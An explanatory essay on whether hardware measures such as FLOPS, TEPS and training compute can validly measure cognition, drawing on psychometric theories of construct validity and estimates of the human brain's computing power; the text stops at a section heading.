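# Construct validity problems when hardware benchmarks are used to measure cognition

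## What FLOPS and TEPS measure, and why they were applied to minds

FLOPS and TEPS measure computer speed. FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) counts arithmetic steps, and TEPS (traversed edges per second) counts the links a computer follows while searching a large network. Engineers devised both to compare machines.

People have also applied FLOPS and TEPS to minds. For decades, roboticists, futurists and philosophers have estimated how much computing a human brain does, in order to compare it with a computer or predict when computers will catch up. More recently, AI researchers and lawmakers have taken the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model as a sign of how capable, or how dangerous, the model will be. In both cases, people treat an amount of hardware activity as evidence of an ability, such as reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists have the same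 difficulty with intelligence tests. They call the issue construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a given attribute.

### Counting arithmetic

A floating-point number is stored as a string of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation (6.02 × 10²³, for example). One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on two such numbers, usually an addition or a multiplication. Speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, written FLOP/s or FLOPS. FLOPS is therefore a rate, although it looks like the plural of FLOP.

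LineShine in Shenzhen, the fastest supercomputer on the public rankings, sustained 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). At that rate, it would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 53 days.

Operations also differ in precision, the number of binary digits (bits) used for each number. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, while eight bits can distinguish at most 256 values. Simulations of weather or nuclear physics need the longer format because small rounding errors accumulate. Neural networks mostly tolerate shorter formats, and a chip can do far more operations per second with them. Buntz (2025), in *Hold your exaflops! Why comparing AI clusters to supercomputers is bananas*, disputed a headline claim that a cluster of Google's AI chips was 24 times as fast as El Capitan, then the leading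 supercomputer. Google's figure of 42.5 exaflop/s was for 8-bit arithmetic, while El Capitan's figure of about 1.7 exaflop/s was for 64-bit arithmetic. Buntz also tested different precisions on a single NVIDIA chip. It multiplied large matrices about 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit numbers, but when it added up millions of 16-bit numbers, the result was not a number.

The Google comparison was also flawed because it compared a theoretical peak with a measured speed. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes peak speed as "a paper computation", the number of operations a processor can finish per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. An Intel Itanium 2 chip that completes 4 operations per cycle at 1.5 billion cycles per second has a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s. No program exceeds that peak, and most fall well short because of the algorithm, the compiler,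 the memory or the programmer's skill. LineShine reached 80 per cent of its 2.736 exaflop/s peak on a problem that suits such machines very well.

Adding up the peaks of many separate machines gives a figure even further from anything a computer has done. Eadline (2023), in *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word*, discusses a report that China had 197 exaflop/s of computing power, when all 500 machines on the main international list totalled 5.24 exaflop/s. The higher figure probably included lower-precision calculations and the data centres of large internet companies. Eadline compares this kind of total to the combined horsepower of about 900,000 ordinary cars, which on paper matches that of a Saturn V rocket.

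### What the LINPACK test requires

Measured FLOP/s figures for supercomputers usually come from LINPACK, the test used to rank the 500 fastest known computers in the TOP500 list, which has appeared twice a year since 1993. The test began in 1979, when the guide to a package of mathematical software included an appendix with timings for 23 computers so that users could estimate how long their own problems would take.

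In the test, a computer solves *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns. This is the school exercise with two equations in *x* and *y*, enlarged until it nearly fills the computer's memory. The equations are dense, meaning practically every unknown appears in every equation. The program first factors the table of coefficients into two triangular tables, which takes most of the operations, and then finds the unknowns one after another by substitution. The procedure needs about (2/3)*n*³ operations in 64-bit arithmetic, and the score is this count divided by the time taken.

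LINPACK measures how fast a machine does arithmetic and deliberately excludes any gain from methods that need less of it. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* bars entrants from using Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices in fewer operations. The score assumes a fixed operation count, so a machine using Strassen's method would get credit for arithmetic it never performed.

The organisers write that the result does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can", and that nobody should treat it as if it did without first showing that it correlates reliably with the workload of interest. A psychologist would require much the same of a test. Scores from June 2026 show why this condition matters. The table lists them in petaflop/s (thousandths of an exaflop/s) for four leading machines on LINPACK, on a version that allows lower precision for part of the work, and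 on HPCG, a test built to resemble data-heavy scientific programs.

| Machine | LINPACK (64-bit) | Mixed precision | HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 7,920 | 22.0 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 16,700 | 17.4 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 11,400 | 14.1 |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 11,600 | 5.6 |

LineShine leads on 64-bit arithmetic but comes last of the four at mixed precision because it has no special circuits for short numbers. The same ten machines still headed the ranking in November (TOP500, 2026). On HPCG, shown in the last column, LineShine delivers about one per cent of its LINPACK speed. In data-heavy work, the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for numbers from memory or from another part of the machine.

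### Why TEPS was added

That gap between calculating and moving data led to TEPS. At a dinner during a supercomputing conference in 2009, Richard Murphy of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and several colleagues agreed that the field needed another test. Murphy explained in Sandia's *New standard proposed for supercomputing* (2010) that LINPACK "doesn't measure performance for the applications we need". He meant matching millions of patient records, scanning security logs and analysing social networks. These tasks require very little arithmetic but a vast number of small, nearly random fetches from memory.

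Mathematicians represent problems of this sort as graphs. A graph consists of points (vertices) and the links between them (edges). In an example from Sandia National Laboratories' *Tougher rating system evaluates nine supercomputer capabilities* (2010), the vertices are people on Facebook and the edges are friendships. The new test took the name Graph 500. Bader, Berry and colleagues (2010), in *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)*, specify the procedure for its main exercise:

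1. A program generates a random list of edges. The entrant picks the number of vertices, always a power of two, and there are 16 edges for every vertex. The generator spreads them unevenly, so that some vertices have very many links and others few, and then shuffles the labels so that neighbours in the graph are not neighbours in memory.
2. The machine turns the list into a graph stored in whatever form the entrant prefers.
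3. The program picks 64 starting vertices at random from those with at least one link.
4. From each starting vertex in turn, the machine runs a breadth-first search. It finds all the neighbours of the start, then all the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on outwards until nothing reachable remains. For every vertex it records a "parent", the vertex from which the search reached it.
5. A checking program confirms that the result is a proper search tree. The tree must contain no loops and must cover everything connected to the start. Each recorded link must exist in the original graph and must join vertices exactly one step apart in distance from the start, and no edge of the graph may join vertices more than one step apart.
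6. The score for a search is the number of edges in the part of the graph that it covered, divided by the time it took. Generating the graph, building it and checking the answer do not count towards that time.

Bader and colleagues explicitly modelled TEPS on FLOPS, but the two units count work differently. They allow any search algorithm and credit every edge in the connected region, whether or not the program inspected it. A program that skips edges and still finds a correct tree therefore scores higher, which is the kind of gain that LINPACK forbids. TEPS measures how fast a program completes searches, expressed in edges per second, rather than literally counting signals sent.

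On the first list, in November 2010, the leading machine ran at 6.6 billion TEPS on a graph with about 1.1 trillion edges, so one search took nearly three minutes. Murphy reported that some owners of machines with high LINPACK rankings had tried the test but not disclosed the results. The two rankings have continued to diverge. Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in Graph500 rankings* (2025) records that the Japanese computer Fugaku held first place on the Graph 500 and seventh on the TOP500 in June 2025. On the next list, the chip maker NVIDIA took the lead with 410 trillion TEPS, enough to search a graph of 35 trillion edges in under a tenth of a second. The company then described the score as a measure of how fast a system can "think", but the benchmark only tests how fast a machine can search a random graph from arbitrary starting points and list each vertex's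 parent in the search.

### From computers to brains

People describe the brain in these terms because it is also a network that carries signals. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry these signals. Each neuron receives input from other neurons. When the input is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, down a long fibre called the axon. The far end of the axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. One neuron typically has thousands of synapses.

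In 2010, Sandia National Laboratories treated the brain as a graph, with neurons as vertices and synapses as edges. It listed the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, among the large graphs that a future machine might analyse. Here the cortex was data for a computer to process. *Brain performance in TEPS*, an article from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, instead scored the brain itself by counting how many synapses pass on a spike each second. A brain cannot run the Graph 500 test, so the score rests on an analogy between a spike crossing a synapse and a computer following an edge.

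AI Impacts had two reasons for estimating the brain's performance in TEPS. First, large computers increasingly spend their time and energy moving data, and the brain also devotes much of its energy and bulk to carrying signals, so communication may well limit both. Second, researchers can count synapses and record spikes, but they do not know how the brain represents its computations, so they cannot say how many "operations" it performs. To estimate its FLOP/s, they first have to decide how much arithmetic to count for each spike at a synapse.

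People estimated the brain's computing power chiefly to forecast when machines would match human beings. They estimated the brain's operations per second, plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money had bought in each past year, and extended the line to find the year it would reach the brain's level. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the retina with image-processing programs that do similar work, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. His 1998 essay *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* concluded that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy enough by about 2020. Neither used FLOPS as the main unit. Moravec counted millions of instructions per second and Kurzweil counted "calculations" per second, and both units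 are less precisely defined than a 64-bit addition.

Kurzweil and Moravec both thought that human-level AI would require the right software as well as fast hardware. Kurzweil predicted it for 2029, well after he expected the hardware to be available, and thought the missing software would come largely from studying how the brain works. Moravec thought that programs would improve as researchers got better machines, and blamed the slow progress of earlier decades on computers that were far too weak. Each forecast therefore also assumes that the software will follow, and an estimate of the brain's speed does not support that assumption.

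### The machine, the training run and the model

People can easily confuse the speed of modern AI hardware, the amount of computation used to train a model, and what the trained model can do.

Hardware speed is a rate, and it is a property of a data centre. The same data centre could train one large model or fifty small ones, or forecast the weather.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the computer repeatedly has the model predict the next token of a text (usually a word or part of one), measures the error, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. By a standard rule of thumb, this takes six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the finished model, called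 inference, takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token of an answer. A model that works through a problem at length before answering uses more inference compute, but its training compute does not change.

A model's capability is what it can do, such as write a working program, prove a theorem, or explain a laboratory procedure. People learn it by testing the model, since neither the rate nor the total amount of computation describes it. Training compute is still a common proxy for capability, partly because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and partly because developers can calculate it before the model exists. Being able to calculate it in advance appeals to lawmakers, some of whom have attached legal duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

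Estimates of the brain are almost always rates, while these legal thresholds are totals, so comparing them requires choosing a length of time. A second of thought, a childhood and the whole of human evolution would give very different totals.

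## What makes a score a valid measure of a mental ability

Psychologists have no physical standard to check a reasoning test against, so they have to infer reasoning from people's answers. They call an attribute inferred this way a construct. Since the 1950s they have developed several competing accounts of when a score is good evidence of a construct. Most of this work concerned people taking tests, but it applies more widely. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), uses "score" for any summary of consistent performance, including measures of objects and institutions, such as a school's dropout rate. By this definition, a computer's FLOP/s is also a score.

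### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result, and valid if the result means what people take it to mean. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts by methods that are as different as possible. If pupils get the same marks on a vocabulary test two weeks in a row, the test is reliable. If the marks also match the range of words the pupils use in conversation, that is some evidence that the test is valid.

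Counts of computer operations are very reliable. If one engineer calculates a model's training compute from its parameters and tokens, and another reads it from the chips' counters, they will get similar totals. Their agreement shows that both counted the arithmetic correctly, but it is not evidence about the model's reasoning. If a developer trains two identical models with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, one on books and the other on random strings of characters, only the first will be able to answer questions.

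### The network around a construct

Psychologists once validated most tests against a criterion, an outcome that people already cared about, such as school grades. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked what to do when no available criterion is good enough. They imagined a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship.) That figure and a description of the study are enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires much more evidence, because the test might instead measure academic ambition.

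Cronbach and Meehl then added more imaginary results. The test correlates .45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is, .55 with how badly a person thinks after painful electric shocks, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation. The case that the test measures anxiety rests on the whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations.

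They called the theory behind such a pattern a nomological network (from the Greek for "law"). It is a set of exact or statistical laws that connect constructs to one another and to observable things. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. To validate a test, researchers derive predictions from the network and collect data to check them. A failed prediction does not by itself show whether the test fails to measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was poor.

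Cronbach and Meehl thought that validity comes in degrees, and they showed how to put rough limits on it. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, here 16 per cent, so at most 84 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variation can reflect creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with success on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, the tentative lower limit on that share is 36 per cent.

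### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske asked for two kinds of evidence that a test is valid. Convergent evidence shows that different measures of one trait agree. Discriminant evidence shows that a test does not correlate too highly with tests of other traits. Scores also partly reflect how people respond to the test's method. For example, some people tick "agree" whatever the question. To separate the effects of trait and method, researchers need to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Campbell and Fiske arranged the resulting correlations in a table.

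One of their examples used data that the psychologist Robert L. Thorndike published in 1936 on a test of social intelligence and a test of "mental alertness", or general intelligence. Each test had a part based on understanding prose and a part based on definitions.

| | Social, prose | Alertness, prose | Social, definitions | Alertness, definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Social, prose** (sense of humour) | – | | | |
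| **Alertness, prose** (comprehension) | .48 | – | | |
| **Social, definitions** (recognising mental states) | .31 | .35 | – | |
| **Alertness, definitions** (vocabulary) | .40 | .48 | .47 | – |

If social intelligence is a separate ability, the two social parts should correlate strongly, but they correlate only .31. That is lower than the correlations for the pairs that share a method but not a trait (.48 and .47), and even for the pairs that share neither (.35 and .40). The social test therefore did not measure a distinct social ability. The two alertness parts correlate .48, which is higher than the pairs that share neither and about the same as the pairs that share only a method.

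Campbell and Fiske found similar problems in much of the published research, and thought the results were worse than most psychologists would have expected. Measures of different traits by the same method often agreed more closely than measures of the same trait by different methods.

### Interpretations, uses and consequences

The psychologist Messick defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both what people conclude from a score and what they do with it. He identified two main threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, a history test with needlessly difficult wording gives poor readers marks that are too low, and a reading test that uses a famous passage gives marks that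 are too high to people who already know it.

Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity. If a test keeps many members of some group out of a course, researchers should find out why. If the cause is a flaw in the test, such as its wording, the test has a validity problem, but if the scores are accurate, Messick regarded the harm as a matter for social policy. Shepard (2016) also wanted researchers to organise validation around particular uses, but she thought Messick's grid of the aspects of validity was a mistake because it encouraged people to separate things that belong together.

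Michael Kane, a testing theorist who built on Messick's work, turned this approach into a procedure. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he asked test users to write out every step between a person's performance and the decision based on it, and then to check each step. For a mathematics test that decides who enters an advanced course, the steps would be roughly these:

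1. Scoring: the marks correctly record how well each student answered.
2. Generalisation: a student would get a similar mark on another set of questions of the same kind.
3. Extrapolation: students who do well on such questions have the skills that the course requires.
4. Decision: students above the pass mark benefit from the advanced course, and the cost of misplacing some of them is acceptable.

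Strong evidence for one step does nothing for the others. Perfect marking does not show that the course helps anyone.

### Validity as cause and effect

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer meets both conditions, since heat exists and makes the mercury expand.

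Under this definition, even a perfect correlation does not make a test valid. The loudness of thunder closely follows the strength of the lightning because the same discharge produces both, but a sound meter measures only the thunder. Borsboom and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to spend less time on how an attribute relates to other attributes and more on how it produces the score. For a reasoning test, that means explaining how differences in reasoning lead people to give different answers.

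These accounts lead to different conclusions about some cases. Suppose scores on a "leadership" test correlate with everything that a theory of leadership predicts, but no single attribute produces the scores. Cronbach and Meehl could still call the test valid relative to that theory, while Borsboom and colleagues could not. Now suppose that an accurate reasoning test harms people because employers use it for jobs that need little reasoning. Messick and Kane would call that use invalid. Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of the test itself, so they would say that the employers are misusing a valid test.

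### When the same score means different things

Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of an ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

The vertical bar means "given". Once someone's ability is known, their group should give no further information about their likely score.

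Two students know equally well how acids react with metals, but one is still learning English. On a chemistry exam with long written questions, the fluent student gets 80 and the learner gets 65. The exam is not invariant between fluent speakers and learners, because a learner who scores 65 knows more chemistry than a fluent speaker who scores 65. Psychologists look for such problems by matching people from both groups on their scores on the rest of the test and checking whether a particular question is still harder for one group.

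FLOP/s fails badly as an invariant measure of reasoning. A person doing the LINPACK test's arithmetic with pencil and paper would take several minutes to multiply two sixteen-digit numbers, which is a speed of under a hundredth of a FLOP/s. Any pocket calculator is faster, yet the person reasons far better. People who estimate the brain's FLOP/s avoid this result by counting activity in neurons instead of the calculations a person completes. They then need a separate argument that an operation in a neuron and one in a chip contribute equally to thinking.

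### Does FLOP/s measure cognition?

Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, a test measures an attribute only if differences in the attribute cause differences in the score, so FLOP/s does not measure cognition. A computer's FLOP/s depends on its chips, memory, wiring and program. Better training data can make a model better at reasoning without changing the data centre's speed. Causation mostly runs the other way, since faster hardware allows more training, which can produce a more capable model. FLOP/s is a valid measure of how fast a machine does arithmetic, and it may also help to predict cognition.

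A model's ability can have some effect on how much compute developers use to train it, because they often try out a design at small scale and train it with more compute if it does well. But the total is the developer's decision, which also depends on its budget, its supply of chips and its confidence in the design.

The best reply comes from Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of temperature. A column of mercury looks nothing like a feeling of heat, but people came to trust it because it rose and fell with how hot things felt, because different observers got the same reading, and because nature looked more regular when they used it. Samples of the same material, for example, melted at nearly the same reading. By the time physicists explained heat as the motion of particles, and so why the mercury expanded, the thermometer had replaced touch as the standard. Physicists also speak of the temperature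 of both the sun and the air in a room, though they measure the two in completely different ways, because a single theory covers both. A defender of FLOP/s could hope for the same development, ending with brains and computers on one scale.

So far the comparison holds only for the early stages. Training compute is fairly regularly related to some measures of language model performance, but no accepted theory connects the number of operations a system performs to how well it reasons, in the way that the physics of heat connects temperature to the expansion of mercury. Temperature also meets Borsboom and colleagues' conditions because heat makes mercury expand, while chip speed fails them as a measure of reasoning because better reasoning does not make a chip run faster.

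Training compute has another weakness under Campbell and Fiske's approach, which is that each model has only one figure for it. If people use that figure to measure reasoning, memory for facts and skill at persuasion, they give the model the same score for all three, even if the model is excellent at one and poor at another. At most, the figure could measure some general ability that the three share. Training compute also tends to rise with the amount of training text and the electricity bill, so a correlation between compute and reasoning would not by itself show which of these mattered.

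In Messick's terms, FLOP/s leaves out almost everything about cognition, including what a system has learned and how it uses it. FLOP/s also varies for reasons unrelated to cognition, such as whether a chip uses 16-bit or 64-bit numbers.

Kane's approach is the most favourable to hardware figures, because it requires evidence only for the claim someone makes. A regulator might use training compute to choose which models to examine, without claiming that compute measures reasoning. The regulator would have to show that the compute figure is accurate, that models above the threshold are more likely to need examining, and that the examinations are worthwhile. Someone who says that a computer matches the human mind because it matches the brain's estimated FLOP/s is making a much bigger claim, which depends almost entirely on the inference from arithmetic speed to mental ability.

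### Construct validity in AI testing

An alternative to measuring hardware is to test what AI models can do. Researchers mostly do this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Many of these benchmarks have validity problems of their own. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A team of 29 experts examined what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored them.

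Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests to compare models, so some apparent differences between models could be due to chance. About half tested abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear, agreed definition. Only half offered any justification that they measured what they were meant to. Thirty-eight per cent reused material from earlier benchmarks or exams, which makes it more likely that the answers were in models' training data. The review ends with eight recommendations, and the team also published a checklist for benchmark developers.

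These findings also matter for hardware figures, because researchers often justify using training compute as a measure of ability by showing that it correlates with benchmark scores. If a benchmark partly measures memorised answers, the correlation partly shows that models trained with more compute memorise more. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test researchers check against it.

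Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that AI researchers should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account. He thinks Borsboom's account assumes too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers who study how models work internally have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as addition. Messick and Kane's approach avoids that problem, but Freiesleben thinks it gives too little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network.

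Freiesleben proposes starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. The theory groups narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, under broad abilities such as reasoning, and places a general factor above those. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task that makes up reasoning, and check that its questions represent the task and were not in the models' training data. They would then combine the results into a reasoning score and compare it with scores for other abilities across many models. In his illustration, reasoning should rise with working memory (holding and using information for a short time) and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

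Borsboom and colleagues object that nomological networks in psychology are too loose. Many different attributes could rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence, so this pattern does not single out reasoning. Freiesleben replies that AI researchers can build much richer networks, because giving a model another benchmark is far easier than giving people another test. Richer networks help, but models trained with more compute tend to do better at many things at once, so two abilities could correlate across models simply because both improve with scale. Adding more benchmarks would not remove that explanation. Schimmack also complains, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, that few psychologists use nomological networks to quantify validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

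A second objection is that Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes humans. Freiesleben accepts that models may need a different network, but wants to begin with the human one so that words such as "reasoning" keep their ordinary meaning. This is a good reason to start with the human network, but it isn't evidence that the network fits models. Some studies suggest that language models can do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, a combination the theory would not predict.

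When results conflict with the network, researchers also have to decide whether the benchmark or the theory is at fault. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, who argued that an experiment tests a whole group of assumptions together. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. But researchers could protect a bad theory indefinitely by blaming one benchmark after another. To guard against this, Cronbach and Meehl required fresh data after every change to the test or the theory.

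### Four roles for a number

A number can measure an ability, predict it, measure a resource it requires, or serve as the basis of a screening rule. Many arguments about hardware and cognition go wrong because people use evidence that a number does one of these things to claim that it does another.

| Role | What someone claims | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The number shows how much of the ability a system has | A theory linking the ability to the number; convergent and discriminant evidence; measurement invariance across the systems compared; for Borsboom and colleagues, proof that the ability causes the score |
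| Predictor | The number helps to forecast the ability | Accurate forecasts for new cases of the relevant kind, with a known margin of error |
| Resource | The ability requires a certain amount, or improves with more | Experiments that change the amount and hold other things constant; for a minimum, evidence that no other design could manage with less |
| Screening rule | The number picks out cases that deserve closer attention | Rates of missed cases and false alarms; the cost of each; comparison with other rules; the effects of using the rule |

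Piano practice is a resource, because nobody can play a concerto without it. Hours of practice also predict skill, so a music school with too many applicants could use them to decide whom to hear. But they don't measure how well someone plays. Two pianists with 5,000 hours each can sound very different, so the school has to listen to them to measure their playing.

Evidence that a resource plays one role in an ability often doesn't show that it plays another. For example, a resource can be essential and still predict little about performance. Pianists need fingers, but counting fingers will not identify the best player in a class where everyone has ten. It is also hard to prove that a given amount of a resource is the minimum needed, because a better method may need less. A better teacher, for instance, may get a pupil to the same standard in half the time.

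The psychologist Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that a test which measures an ability equally well in every group will generally not predict equally well in every group. Suppose such a test is given to two groups, and one group has more of the ability on average. Every score includes some luck, so the best estimate of a person's true ability lies between their own score and their group's average. Two people with the same score but from different groups therefore get different forecasts.

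A screening rule can work with a fairly weak predictor if missed cases are rare and a closer look takes little effort. The cut-off then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on the evidence. The rule may also change what people do. Once applicants know that the music school counts practice hours, some will spend them playing easy scales, and hours will predict skill less well than before.

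## What it means to call a computer equivalent to the human brain

When people call a computer equivalent to a human brain, they usually mean that its speed matches some estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. These estimates differ enormously because neuroscientists do not know how the brain does most of what it does, and because the people making the estimates have often answered different questions.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He tried to clarify the questions involved as well as answer them, drawing on conversations with more than 30 experts. He began the project thinking that "the brain's FLOP/s" might have an agreed meaning, but came to doubt it.

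### Enough, the minimum and the equivalent

Carlsmith explains the difficulty with a bridge. Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge, and the only bridge anyone there knows is made of steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel, and conclude that 100,000 bricks would be enough. That doesn't make 100,000 the minimum, because a better design might need only half as many. The engineer also can't say how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to without knowing which property to match, such as the load it carries, its weight or its price.

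A rate of FLOP/s is sufficient if some program running at that rate could do every cognitive task that a brain can, and it is the minimum if no program could do so at a lower rate. One working program is enough to show that a rate is sufficient, but showing that it is the minimum requires ruling out every program that runs at a lower rate.

Carlsmith mainly looks for a rate of computation sufficient to match the human brain at tasks. By a task he means producing the right outputs from given inputs, such as reading a description of a hard programming problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. He leaves aside whether the machine would be conscious. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and moves data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Real machines often fall short of this, as LineShine does on data-heavy work.

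### Four things people could mean

Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" into four groups and finds problems with all of them.

The least restrictive meaning is the smallest number of FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. This minimum is very hard to estimate because the brain is only one example of how to do them. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells, fit it inside a skull, and run it on about 20 watts. A programmer with a modern chip has none of these restrictions and might need far fewer operations. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised the foundation, expected the brain to be close to the best possible at some tasks. If so, the brain would be a better guide to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. Even a correct minimum would not help much in predicting when engineers will find a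 program that achieves it.

A stricter meaning requires the computer to do the tasks the way the brain does, but it is hard to decide how close the resemblance must be. Simulating every molecule is surely unnecessary. But a computer that only divided the work between two halves, as the brain does, and did everything within each half as efficiently as possible would hardly resemble a brain.

A physical system can have several correct descriptions at once, so "the brain's algorithm" may not refer to a single algorithm. Carlsmith's example is the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, running the video game *Donkey Kong*. A program could imitate the chip transistor by transistor, treat small groups of transistors as logic gates, or copy only what its adding circuits do. Each program would play the game as the 6502 does, but they would need very different numbers of FLOP/s. Nick Beckstead, another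 researcher, suggested allowing only programs whose states and steps all correspond to states and steps of the brain. Carlsmith thinks something like this might work, but the suggestion does not specify how exact the correspondence must be.

People might instead mean the FLOP/s of a system that researchers could find or train. Carlsmith prefers the version that counts the FLOP/s the first human-built system to match the brain will use, since that bears most directly on when such a system will arrive. Estimating it requires knowing which research programmes will succeed, how much data they will need, and what training will produce, none of which researchers can learn by studying neurons.

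The remaining group treats the brain as a kind of computer and estimates how many operations it performs. The estimate depends on what counts as an operation. Far more ion channels (tiny gates in a neuron's membrane) open and close each second than spikes cross synapses, and neither event is a floating-point operation.

Carlsmith finds one idea in this group promising, which is to measure a machine by the FLOP/s required for the most demanding useful task that an ideal programmer could make it do. This gives the right answer for a computer chip, because no programmer can get more arithmetic out of a chip than it performs. Applying it to a brain requires deciding what counts as programming. If only teaching and talking count, the brain's own ways of learning limit the result. If surgeons may adjust individual synapses, at some point they are building a different device.

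### Multiplying synapses by spikes

The most common way to compare a computer with the brain numerically is to estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to model the brain's signalling well enough to do the same tasks. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method.

Suppose the brain has 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, which makes 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. If a spike arrives at each synapse once every two seconds on average, 2.5 × 10¹⁴ spikes cross synapses every second. Each spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can model that with one addition, so the total is 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

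All three inputs are uncertain. Carlsmith uses these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP for each spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| **Total FLOP/s** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

The higher figure of 100 FLOP allows for complications. For example, a spike's effect on the receiving neuron rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one engineer's model of this takes 40 operations.

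A model must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of the 100 billion neurons, which again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His allowance for learning also has an upper end of 10¹⁷. He guesses that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, add little to the total, mainly because neuroscientists tend to treat them as secondary. Carlsmith says he started from one FLOP per spike and checked how much a cushion of 10 to 100 times would cover, so the similarity of these ranges is not independent confirmation.

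These estimates depend heavily on the assumed firing rate, which many earlier ones put at 10 or even 100 spikes per second. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore prefers a rate below one spike per second.

Other modelling choices can give totals well outside the range. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, needs at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, and it used about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, the whole brain would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s. However, recordings suggest that the activity of a few thousand neighbouring neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. If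 so, a computer might model whole groups of neurons at once and need far less than 10¹³ FLOP/s.

### Copying a part, and limits from energy

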